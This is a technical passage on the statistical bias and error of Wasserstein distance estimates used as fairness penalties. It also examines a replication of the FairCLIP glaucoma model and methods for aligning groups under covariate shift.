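Every distance in these experiments is an estimate. It can be wrong because the data contain too few people, because each training batch contains only some of them, or because the critic is not the best possible one. Small samples make two groups look farther apart than they are, while a weak critic can make them look closer together.

### Sample size and dimension

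Even if two groups have identical distributions, samples from them will differ. Mass has to move between the two samples, so the distance between them is positive although the true distance is zero.

The exact W1 distance between random samples is, on average, at least the true distance between the populations. This follows from the dual form of W1. The best critic for the populations has a gap on the samples that averages to the true W1, and the best critic for each pair of samples has a gap at least as large.

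In d > 2 dimensions, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of people in each sample. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) traces this rate to work from the 1960s and extends it to W2 and other versions of the distance. The rate arises because n points cannot be close to every part of a high-dimensional space. Balls of radius r around the points have a total volume proportional to n × r^d, so if r is much smaller than n^(−1/d), they cover very little of the space. Most of the population's mass then lies farther than r from every sampled point and has to be moved at least that far. Choosing the n points deliberately instead of at random would not improve the rate.

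For representations with d dimensions, halving the error in the estimated distance takes 2^d times as many people. For single scores, the error falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of people, so halving it takes four times as many.

| Dimensions | 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times as much data to halve the error | 4 | 8 | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) estimated the distance between pairs of samples drawn from the same 20-dimensional Gaussian distribution. The true distance was zero, but the estimates were still far from zero with 10,000 points in each sample. Extrapolating, they calculated that reducing the error to 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ points, and reducing it to 0.01 would take more than 10⁴⁰.

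### When the data fill fewer dimensions

The rate at which the error falls with the number of samples, n, depends on how many dimensions the data occupy, which can be far fewer than the length of the vector. If 64-number representations all lie on a three-dimensional surface, the error falls as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data.

The faster rate can also hold when the data lie only near such a surface. For data no more than 1 unit across, Weed and Bach show that points within a distance ε of a d-dimensional set have this rate until n reaches about (3ε)^(−d), which is about 37,000 people when d = 3 and ε = 0.01. Beyond that number, the other dimensions begin to slow the improvement.

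Clusters help even more. If the data fall into m clusters of radius Δ, the error in W1 is at most 12√(m/n) until n reaches m/(2Δ)². For 10 clusters of radius 0.01, this bound holds for up to 25,000 people, and quadrupling the data within that range halves it. The bound is loose (0.24 for 25,000 people), so it is a better guide to how fast the error falls than to its size. A network trained to separate high earners from others may well produce clusters, but only inspecting the representations can confirm this.

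### Rates for sliced and Sinkhorn distances

The sliced distance avoids the slow rate because every projection is one-dimensional. It averages W1 over all directions, so its error is at most the average error of the projections. For data in a limited range, this error is of order 1/√n in any number of dimensions. Using k random directions instead of all of them adds an error of order 1/√k. But the sliced distance that must be detected shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

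With suitable amounts of smoothing, Sinkhorn distances can also have an error of order 1/√n, as Genevay and colleagues proved in 2019 (cited in Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin, 2019, *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*). When Stanczuk and colleagues repeated their 20-dimensional test with the corrected Sinkhorn distance and ε = 100, the estimate was close to zero with only 500 points per sample.

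However, two random points from that Gaussian are typically only about 6.3 apart, so ε = 100 smooths very strongly. The result is nearly a maximum mean discrepancy, a different quantity that has a fast rate of its own. A small ε keeps the result close to the Wasserstein distance, but it brings back the slow rate, so the estimate is imprecise.

### Small batches reward shrinking

Sampling error is larger during training because each step uses a small batch. In the extreme case, a batch has one member of each group, with both scores drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. The true distance is zero because the groups have the same distribution, but the estimate is the distance between the two scores. If one score is u, the average distance to the other is u²/2 + (1 − u)²/2, which averages 1/3 over all values of u.

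Larger batches reduce the bias but do not remove it. The table gives the expected estimates for two identical groups with evenly spread scores.

| Members of each group in the batch | 1 | 2 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected W1 | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.135 | 0.062 | 0.044 | 0.020 |
| Expected squared W2 | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.030 | 0.0065 | 0.0033 | 0.0007 |

This bias affects training because it depends on the scale of the representation. A constant bias would have no gradient and so would do no harm. If the encoder multiplies every score by s, the expected W1 for one member per group becomes s/3, so the penalty is lowest when everyone has the same score. Reducing s from 1 to 0.1 lowers the expected penalty from 0.333 to 0.033, although the true distance is zero throughout.

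Averaged over batches, the penalty's gradient pushes each person's score towards 0.5 in both groups. The derivative of the penalty with respect to a score of u is the chance that the other score is lower minus the chance that it is higher, which is u − (1 − u) = 2u − 1. A score of 0.9 has a derivative of 0.8, so training pushes it down, and a score of 0.1 has a derivative of −0.8, so training pushes it up. Only the task loss opposes this, because it rises when training removes information that the head needs.

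Stanczuk and colleagues found a similar false minimum in image generation. In more than about 15 dimensions, a random batch from a Gaussian was closer, on average, to copies of the distribution's mean than to a second random batch. A batch of identical average faces likewise scored better than a batch of real ones. One of the two distributions was fixed in their experiment, but an encoder controls both groups' representations, so it can shrink both and reduce the penalty to zero.

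Small batches can also put the minimum in the wrong place. Suppose a representation is either 0 or 1, 10% of group A are at 1, and each batch contains five members of A. In about 59% of batches, no member of A is at 1. If the encoder can choose the share of group B at 1, the expected W1 is smallest when that share is 0%, not 10%, because the minimum is at the median of A's batch shares. Stanczuk and colleagues cite a 2017 theorem about this kind of example, which shows that for any batch size, there are two distributions for which the expected gradient is wrong by at least 0.27. Averaging gradients over more batches does not correct this error.

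### Rare groups

The size of the smaller group determines most of the bias. Suppose a batch has 100 people with evenly spread scores and the groups are identical. The expected W1 is 0.062 with 50 people from each group, about 0.10 with 90 and 10, and 1/3 with 99 and 1. It is also exactly 1/3 with one person from each group. Adding people to the larger group doesn't reduce the bias when the smaller group has only one person, because all the mass still has to move to or from a single score.

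Many batches may give no estimate of the distance because they contain nobody from one of the groups. If a group makes up 1% of the data, 37% of random batches of 100 people contain none of its members. A penalty for equalised odds makes missing groups more likely because it splits each group again by outcome.

Balanced batches are the simplest remedy. Rodríguez-Vítores and colleagues draw a fixed number of people from each group, and for equalised odds a fixed number from each combination of group and outcome. In the example above, taking 50 people from each group instead of 90 and 10 cuts the bias by about 40%. But if the minority has only 200 members in the data, batches will reuse them often, and the penalty will align the majority with those 200 people instead of the population they represent.

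Another remedy is to store representations from recent batches and add them to the sample used to estimate the distance. A batch with one woman and 500 stored women gives nearly the same bias as a batch with 501 women. This adds little computation because gradients are still computed only for the people in the current batch. But the stored representations come from earlier versions of the encoder, so they have to be replaced often enough to stay close to the current encoder's output. Risser and colleagues avoid this problem for scores by rescoring the training set.

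A third approach subtracts the bias. Draw two batches from each group, A₁ and A₂ from one and B₁ and B₂ from the other, and compute

$$W(A_1,B_1)-\tfrac12W(A_1,A_2)-\tfrac12W(B_1,B_2)$$

When the groups are identical, all three distances have the same expected value, so the corrected estimate is zero on average. In the example with one score per batch, it is 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/6 = 0 at s = 1 and 0 at any other scale, so shrinking the scores does not lower the penalty. The correction is too large when the groups are far apart. If group A's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and group B's from 2 to 3, the expected distance between one member of each group is already correct at 2, but the subtraction reduces it to 1.67.

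The two batches from each group have to be different, because comparing a batch with itself, as the corrected Sinkhorn distance does, removes the bias from entropy but not the bias from sampling. For small ε, a batch's uncorrected distance to itself is nearly zero, so the correction subtracts almost nothing. In 2020 Fatras and colleagues trained a generator with the corrected distance, averaged over batches, and it learned to reproduce a mixture of eight Gaussians in a plane. They did not test the method on images. When Stanczuk and colleagues applied it to photographs of faces, the generator produced blurry, similar images at every ε from 0.01 to 100. They attribute this partly to measuring distances between images pixel by pixel, so the test does not isolate the effect of batch size.

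### How far critics fall from the exact distance

Using a critic to estimate the distance adds further errors. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) lists three causes: the network can represent only some functions, the method of limiting its slope is imperfect, and training stops before the critic is optimal. A linear critic is an extreme case of the first cause.

Mallasto and colleagues measured the combined effect in 2019. They trained small critics for 500 steps to estimate the distance between pairs of image sets, with 512 images in each set, and calculated the exact distances with a standard solver.

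| | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 12.65 | 24.78 | 43.07 |
| Critic with clipping | 2.03 | 4.00 | 20.93 |
| Critic with gradient penalty | 4.21 | 11.10 | 28.17 |
| Critic with c-transform | 12.64 | 24.77 | 43.06 |

In the c-transform method, the critic assigns values to one set of images, and a formula gives each image in the other set the largest value that the distances between images allow. This method does not limit the critic's slope. The estimate was almost exact when computed on all 512 images at once. Averaged over batches of 64, the same critic's estimate for MNIST was 13.87, about 10% too high because of the batch bias.

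The other two critics had not fully converged, even after 15,000 steps in a longer run on CIFAR-10. Batch size during training also affected the estimates. The gradient-penalty critic's estimate for MNIST was 4.21 after training on all 512 images at once and 1.49 after training on batches of 64.

Stanczuk and colleagues trained a gradient-penalty critic for much longer, running 300,000 steps in batches of 64 on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and tried many settings. To allow for imperfect control of the slope, they divided the critic's gap by the steepest slope they measured. The resulting estimate was about ten times smaller than the exact distance between the sets, which was 41.21.

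Both sets in that comparison came from the same collection. If the split was random, the underlying distributions are identical and the whole distance of 41.21 between the sets is sampling error. The critic's figure is then a poor estimate of the distance between the sets but a better estimate of the distance between the distributions. A test in two dimensions, where sampling error is small, is stronger evidence against the critic. In that test, a generator learned a mixture of eight Gaussians, and its true distance from the target ended up 6.92 times the critic's corrected estimate.

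### Tests with a known distance

Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, removed the uncertainty by building pairs of distributions for which they knew W1:

1. They chose a function with a slope of 1 almost everywhere. It was the lowest of several cones, each equal to the distance from a random centre plus a constant.
2. They drew points from one distribution and moved each straight downhill, so that the function's value fell by exactly the distance travelled.
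3. The moved points formed the second distribution, and the average distance travelled was W1.

The last step follows from duality. The chosen function is a valid critic, and its gap equals the transport cost of these moves. No valid critic's gap can exceed the cost of any transport plan, so no plan can have a lower cost than these moves.

The researchers applied this to generated images and to points spread evenly through cubes of 2 to 128 dimensions. The table gives results for the simpler pair of each kind of image. "Direction" is the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

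| | CIFAR-10: W1 | Direction | CelebA: W1 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 29.66 | 1 | 58.24 | 1 |
| Clipping | far above 100 | 0.25 | far above 100 | 0.35 |
| Gradient penalty | 66.25 | 0.94 | 212.07 | 0.96 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20.44 | 0.36 | 178.77 | 0.36 |
| Learned transport map | 24.29 | 0.95 | 37.92 | 0.97 |
| Exact solver on 4,096 samples | 31.16 | 0.78 | 66.03 | 0.64 |

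Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. The learned map uses a second network to compute where to move each point.

Here the gradient-penalty critic overestimated the distance, while in the two earlier studies it underestimated it. The difference comes at least partly from the critic's slope. If the slope is at most 1, the critic's gap cannot exceed W1 except through sampling error, so a gap of 212 means that the slope was well above 1 in places. Stanczuk and colleagues divided by the slope, but Korotin and colleagues did not. Arjovsky and colleagues described their critic's gap as an estimate of the distance only up to a constant factor.

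The direction of the gradient was much more accurate than the size of the estimate. This matters because the encoder uses only the gradient, and adjusting λ can correct a wrong scale. The directions were less accurate on the cubes. In 64 dimensions, the gradient-penalty critic's cosine fell from 0.92 with 4 cones to 0.53 with 256, and the clipped critic's fell from 0.39 to 0.14.

The exact solver did well on images, probably because images vary along far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. On the high-dimensional cubes, it greatly overestimated the distance, and its gradient was nearly perpendicular to the true one. Calculating the distance exactly on a small sample can therefore be less useful for training than using an approximate critic, which learns from many batches.

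All these results come from single training runs on fixed artificial pairs, whereas a critic in fairness training has to follow an encoder that keeps changing. *A Statistical Learning Perspective on Semi-dual Adversarial Neural Optimal Transport Solvers* (2025) studied a related problem, the accuracy of learned transport maps for squared distances in 8 to 128 dimensions. Even with few training samples, these maps were much more accurate than a simple shift or a linear map, but accurate maps do not guarantee that a W1 critic's gap is accurate.

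### Clipping and its replacements

Limiting a critic's slope is an unsolved problem. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) calls the current methods unsatisfactory and says the gradient penalty is the preferred one. The measurements of direction above support that preference. However, Leteno and colleagues trained better text classifiers with clipping than with newer methods.

These findings are compatible, because Leteno and colleagues evaluated the final classifiers rather than the estimates of the distance. They also chose the clipping range separately for their tasks, which may have favoured clipping, and they published no figures for the alternatives. The most accurate estimator is not always the best penalty. In image generation, for example, Mallasto and colleagues found that the c-transform tracked the distance between batches best but produced blurry images, while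 the less accurate gradient penalty produced the best images.

Accuracy matters more when someone uses the distance to guarantee a limit on the gap between groups' average scores. If a prediction head has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a critic estimates W1 at 0.05, the averages appear to differ by at most 0.05. If that estimate is ten times too small, the real limit is 0.5.

### Checking an estimate

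An organisation can check the distance after training, when the encoder no longer changes and there is time for slower methods:

1. Compute representations for people whom neither the encoder nor the critic saw in training. An encoder can align the people in its training data without aligning new ones.
2. Calculate the exact distance between the two groups in this held-out data. Stanczuk and colleagues solved problems with 10,000 members per group.
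3. Train a new critic on half of the held-out people and measure its gap on the other half. Divide the gap by an upper limit on the critic's Lipschitz constant, such as the product of its layers' constants.
4. Shuffle the group labels at random, keeping the group sizes the same, and calculate the exact distance again. Repeat this several hundred times. To check equalised odds, shuffle only among people with the same outcome.

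The exact distance between the samples is too high on average, and the critic's corrected gap is too low, so on average the true W1 lies between them. The gap's sampling error is of order 1/√n because the critic is fixed before it is evaluated on the second half of the data. The two estimates may be far apart when the representation has many dimensions.

The shuffled labels show how large a distance chance alone would produce. If the exact distance is 0.60 and the shuffled distances range from 0.55 to 0.61, the result is no evidence that the groups differ. If the shuffled distances range from 0.10 to 0.14, nearly all of the 0.60 is likely to be real. Subtracting the average shuffled distance would overcorrect, because the bias is smaller when the groups are far apart. If every score in group A is below every score in group B, W1 is the difference between the group averages, and its estimate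 has no bias.

Knowing the distance expected by chance also helps in judging published results. In a random batch of 50 people from Adult, W1 between men's and women's scores would average about 0.09 by chance if the scores were evenly spread. In the race experiment of Feng and colleagues, representations had 10 dimensions and the smallest groups had a few hundred members. If the representations filled those dimensions over a range of about 1, chance alone would produce distances of several tenths, far above the 0.001 to 0.002 in their table. Either the representations were much more concentrated, or the calculation did not measure the full distance.

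Group information can remain even when the distance is far below the baseline. In the earlier example of 500 men and 500 women at alternating points between 0 and 1, W1 is 0.001, compared with about 0.02 after shuffling the labels. A classifier can still identify every person's group.

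## Whether a smaller distance makes a model fairer

A penalty can greatly reduce the distance between groups without making the decisions fairer. Researchers in Amsterdam found this in 2025 when they repeated an experiment with FairCLIP, a model for detecting glaucoma in images of the retina.

### The original experiment

*FairCLIP* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2024) starts from CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with text. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and it multiplies their outputs together to get a similarity score. Luo and colleagues collected a retinal image and a doctor's note for each of 10,000 patients, of whom 7,690 were White, 1,491 were Black and 819 were Asian. They trained CLIP further on 7,000 of these pairs to raise the similarity between each image and its own note and lower it for mismatched pairs. They kept the rest for validation and testing.

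FairCLIP adds a penalty to this training:

$$L=L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda\sum_a S(\mu_a,\mu)$$

μₐ is the distribution of similarity scores between each image from group a and its own note, μ is the same distribution for the whole batch, and S is the Sinkhorn distance. The researchers set λ to 10⁻⁷ and trained a separate model for each protected attribute.

To make a diagnosis, the model compares the image with the phrases "A photo of glaucoma" and "A photo of non-glaucoma" and chooses the more similar one, so it needs no classification head. The table gives the parity gaps in percentage points, averaged over three runs. For race and language, which have three groups each, the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest rates.

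| | Smaller model, no penalty | Smaller model, penalty | Larger model, no penalty | Larger model, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 15.4 | 6.1 | 10.1 | 17.8 |
| Gender | 4.3 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Ethnicity | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.8 | 9.4 |
| Language | 11.1 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 11.6 |

Accuracy, measured by AUC, rose in all eight comparisons, from 67.8% to between 68.7% and 70.2%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with glaucoma scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 50%.

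Luo and colleagues concluded that FairCLIP improved both fairness and accuracy, but every parity gap grew in the larger model. They relied mainly on a combined measure, which divides the overall AUC by 1 plus the sum of the differences between each group's AUC and the overall AUC. For race in the larger model, this measure improved from 63.5% to 66.5% while the parity gap grew by nearly 8 points. In the supplement to *FairCLIP* (2024), which reports results for models with further end-to-end training, AUC rose in all eight comparisons but the parity gap grew in six.

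### The replication

In *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025) repeated the work with the same data and the official code, again with three runs per model. They also built FairCLIP+, which penalises differences in several attributes at once. The table gives their results for the smaller model, where the distance is between Black patients' scores and all patients' scores.

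| | Distance, Black patients | Parity gap, race | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12,182 ± 7,687 | 8.8 ± 5.7 | 70.1 ± 1.6 |
| Penalty on race | 31 ± 36 | 11.8 ± 6.8 | 66.3 ± 1.6 |
| Penalty on language | 50 ± 21 | 6.8 ± 9.9 | 64.2 ± 1.6 |
| Penalty on race and gender | 10 ± 5 | 10.1 ± 2.6 | 67.8 ± 2.1 |

Bakker and colleagues trained four models, each with a penalty on one attribute: race, gender, ethnicity or language. The race penalty reduced the distance by a factor of almost 400, but the average parity gap rose. The model trained to align language groups had the smallest average gap. With the gender penalty, the parity gap for gender rose from 3.0 to 5.7 points. The gaps for ethnicity and language fell when those attributes were penalised. AUC fell by 4 to 6 points in all four models.

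Another test of the method used FairFace, a set of photographs roughly balanced by race and gender, where the task was to predict gender. The parity gap between races was 22.7 points without the penalty and 22.4 with it, and AUC was about 98% either way.

### Differences between the paper and its code

The official code does not compute the penalty that the paper describes. In the paper, a patient's score is the similarity between the patient's image Iᵢ and note Tᵢ. Bakker and colleagues found that the code instead takes the diagonal of the matrix ITᵀTIᵀ, whose entries are

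$$\sum_j (I_i\cdot T_j)^2$$

The code's score is the sum of the squared similarities between a patient's image and every note in the batch. If an image has a similarity of 0.3 with its own note and 0.2 and 0.1 with two others, the paper's score is 0.3 and the code's is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. The code's score could still be 0.14 if the image matched one of the other notes best.

The code also divides a group's scores by their sum. Any 32 scores then average 1/32, so the penalty cannot measure differences between groups' average scores.

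The code appeared to choose the best version of each model using the test set instead of the validation set, which makes results look better than they would be on new patients. If chance alone moved the AUC independently by about 2 points after each of ten passes through the data, the best of the ten values would be about 3 points above their average. That is larger than the gains in the original paper, although the same bias may also have raised the scores of the models without a penalty.

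Bakker and colleagues chose models on the validation set and wrote a corrected implementation that follows the paper. Its results were also mixed. They had tuned the settings using gender, and with a penalty on gender, the parity gap was 1.6 ± 2.1 points and AUC was 70.0%, about the same as without a penalty. With a penalty on race, the gap was 12.6 ± 11.0 points and AUC was only 59.5%.

The corrected race model is a poor test of whether a smaller distance helps, because the penalty did not consistently reduce its distance. On the paper's score, the distance for Black patients was 0.09 without the penalty and 0.14 with it. The effect of ordinary training also depends on the score. It raised the distance for Black patients from 1,503 to 12,182 on the code's score but lowered it from 0.36 to 0.09 on the paper's.

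Bakker and colleagues emailed their preliminary results and questions to the original team and received no response. There appears to be no published reply.

### Why the decisions did not become fairer

The distance fell enormously with the official code, so a failure to reduce it cannot be the explanation. A likelier explanation is that the penalty aligns the wrong score. The diagnosis depends on which of two fixed phrases an image is closer to, while the penalty compares groups on how similar images are to patients' notes. If every image had a similarity of 0.30 with its own note, the paper's penalty would be zero, but all the men's images could still be closer to the glaucoma phrase and all the women's closer to the other. Applying the penalty to the difference between the two phrase similarities would test this explanation, because W1 between groups on that score does limit the average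 parity gap.

The model may also have made everyone's scores more alike, which would reduce every distance. The penalty on race reduced the distances for gender, ethnicity and language groups too, by factors of about 30 to 700. Bakker and colleagues suggest that this happened because the groups overlap, but they also found that the attributes looked roughly independent, in which case aligning races would do little to align genders. Dividing by the sum cancels a uniform shrinking of the scores, but scores of 1 and 3 could still move to 1.9 and 2.1, which have the same sum. The published results do not include the spread of the scores, which would show whether this happened.

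It is unclear whether the penalty caused these changes. If the code divides the scores by their sums, the resulting scores lie between 0 and 1, and a weight of 10⁻⁷ makes the penalty less than a millionth of the total loss. Running the FairCLIP code with λ = 0 would separate the penalty's effect from any other difference in training.

Three runs are also too few to measure a change in the parity gap. For race, the gap rose by 3.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −11 to +17 points. The replication therefore does not rule out the 9.3-point improvement that Luo and colleagues reported, which itself has a margin of error of at least 11 points. The evidence for a loss of accuracy is stronger. AUC fell by 3.8 ± 3.7 points for the race model and 5.9 ± 3.7 points for the language model.

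Reliably detecting a 3-point change in the parity gap would take about 70 runs of each model. Bakker and colleagues' runs took about 13 minutes with the penalty and 5 minutes without it, so the 140 runs would take about 21 hours on one graphics processor. They used 990 hours in total, mostly to search for better settings.

More runs would not solve the problem of small groups. If the 2,000 test patients have the same mix as the whole dataset, about 34 prefer Spanish and 16 prefer a language other than English or Spanish. If a model diagnosed glaucoma in half of each group on average, chance alone would produce a parity gap of about 14 points between the three language groups. Bakker and colleagues measured language gaps of 7.4 points without the penalty and 5.3 with it in the smaller model.

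Such small gaps can arise when a model gives nearly everyone the same diagnosis. The language model's race gap of 6.8 ± 9.9 points also suggests this. With three runs, these figures are possible only if one run had a gap of about 18 points and the other two averaged about 1. If half the patients received each diagnosis, chance would produce a gap of about 5 points between the race groups. Neither team published the share of patients diagnosed with glaucoma in each run, which would show whether this happened.

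### Group information in the notes

Another problem with the data, noted in *FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026), is that many of the notes state the patient's age, sex or race. One begins by describing an 81-year-old White, non-Hispanic man. Training an image encoder to match such notes rewards it for finding signs of sex and race in the retina. In the FairFace experiment, the training text stated each person's age, race and gender.

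FairEnc uses a language model to rewrite each note without these details, then produce five more versions with random details. The text encoder learns to give all versions of a note similar representations. For the image encoder, the method combines a limit on mutual information with adversaries that predict several attributes. Elhabebe and colleagues report smaller gaps in parity and equalised odds on the glaucoma data. They also report that the method remained fairer than others, with competitive accuracy, on colour photographs of the retina, a different kind of image.

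### Testing for remaining group information

Luo and colleagues and Bakker and colleagues both trained new linear classifiers, or probes, on the image representations, but these predicted glaucoma, not the patient's group. The same method can measure leakage if the probes predict the group:

1. Train the probes on the vectors that later users will receive. For FairCLIP, these are the image representations, not the similarity scores.
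2. Use people whom the encoder did not see in training, and divide them into sets for training, tuning and testing the probes.
3. Standardise each number in the representation, so that a probe can use differences that the encoder has shrunk. The probes in both FairCLIP studies included a layer that does this.
4. Train a linear probe, a small neural network and a larger one, each from several random starts. Choose the best on the tuning set and report its balanced accuracy on the test set.
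5. Repeat with more training data. If accuracy is still rising, a larger sample would probably reveal more group information.
6. Train the same probes on representations from an encoder with no penalty, to see how much the penalty removed.

Checking equalised odds means training and testing the probes separately on people with each true outcome. All these tests are less precise when groups are small. With about 80 Hispanic patients in the test set, a balanced accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of nearly 6 points, so a probe that scored 54% could not be distinguished from one that was guessing.

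Leteno and colleagues found that decisions can become much more equal while leakage barely changes, so an organisation that shares representations also needs to test them on new tasks. It can train new heads to predict outcomes not used to train the encoder, then measure each head's parity gap and error rates. The most useful tasks are those whose outcomes differ between groups, because group information is most helpful for predicting them.

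Tests on people from the same source as the training data can miss problems that appear elsewhere. A hospital could apply the frozen encoder, head and decision threshold to patients from another hospital, then measure accuracy and the gaps between groups again. It should also train new probes on those patients, since their representations may encode group information differently.

### Aligning groups in new data

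If the population changes after training, an encoder can also align the groups using people from the new population. Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Fairness under Covariate Shift* with only 50 new people, knowing their groups but not their outcomes. Covariate shift means that people's features become more or less common, but people with the same features and group still have the same chance of each outcome.

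Applying the penalty to the new people can fail when only one group changes. Suppose the training data include men of all ages but only young women, and the model is then used on older women. The penalty moves the older women's representations to where the men's are. The prediction head learned what to predict there almost entirely from men, so it applies the men's pattern to the older women.

Havaldar and colleagues therefore added a term that makes the network more confident about people who are rare in the training data:

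$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\eta\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}e^{-r(z_i)}H_i+\lambda W_2(\mu_A,\mu_B)$$

The sum and the distance cover the m new people. Hᵢ is the entropy of the prediction for person i, which is highest when the two outcomes seem equally likely. The ratio r compares how common a representation is in the training data with how common it is in the new data, and a second network learns to estimate this ratio. η is the weight on the new term.

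The reasoning is that the loss on new people exceeds the training loss by the average of (1 − r) times each new person's expected loss. Since 1 − r is never more than e⁻ʳ, the new term limits this excess if entropy is a reasonable guide to the loss. This condition fails when the network is confidently wrong, because its entropy is low but its loss is high. To make such errors less likely, Havaldar and colleagues trained the network for 15 passes on only the labelled data before adding the other terms.

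They tested the method on four datasets by selecting test sets with unusual features, and ran each experiment 50 times. On a small version of Adult with η = 1, varying λ gave these results:

| λ | Error | Equalised odds gap, points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% ± 1.4 | 9.1 ± 3 |
| 0.001 | 15.8% ± 1.4 | 9.9 ± 3 |
| 0.005 | 14.9% ± 1.4 | 9.8 ± 3 |
| 0.01 | 14.8% ± 1.3 | 7.5 ± 3 |
| 0.1 | 17.9% ± 16.0 | 7.4 ± 4 |
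| 1 | 42.3% ± 32.6 | 9.3 ± 6 |

The best setting reduced the gap by only 1.6 points compared with no Wasserstein penalty. The entropy term made a larger difference. With λ fixed at 0.01, raising η from 0 to 1 cut the error from 23.8% to 14.8% and the gap from 13.1 to 7.5 points.

The most striking result came from a dataset on drug use, in a test where only one group's features shifted. Adding the entropy term to the Wasserstein penalty reduced the gap from 7.6 to 0.6 points and the error from 35.9% to 31.9%. But with the entropy term, the error varied by only 0.2 points across the 50 runs, which could mean that the network gave almost everyone the same prediction. The paper does not report the error of a constant prediction for comparison.

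Havaldar and colleagues attribute the poor results at high λ to overfitting, since the penalty aligns the representations of only 50 people. An organisation using this method should therefore measure the distance, leakage and gaps on people from the new population who were not among those 50. It needs the true outcomes of some of them to check equalised odds.
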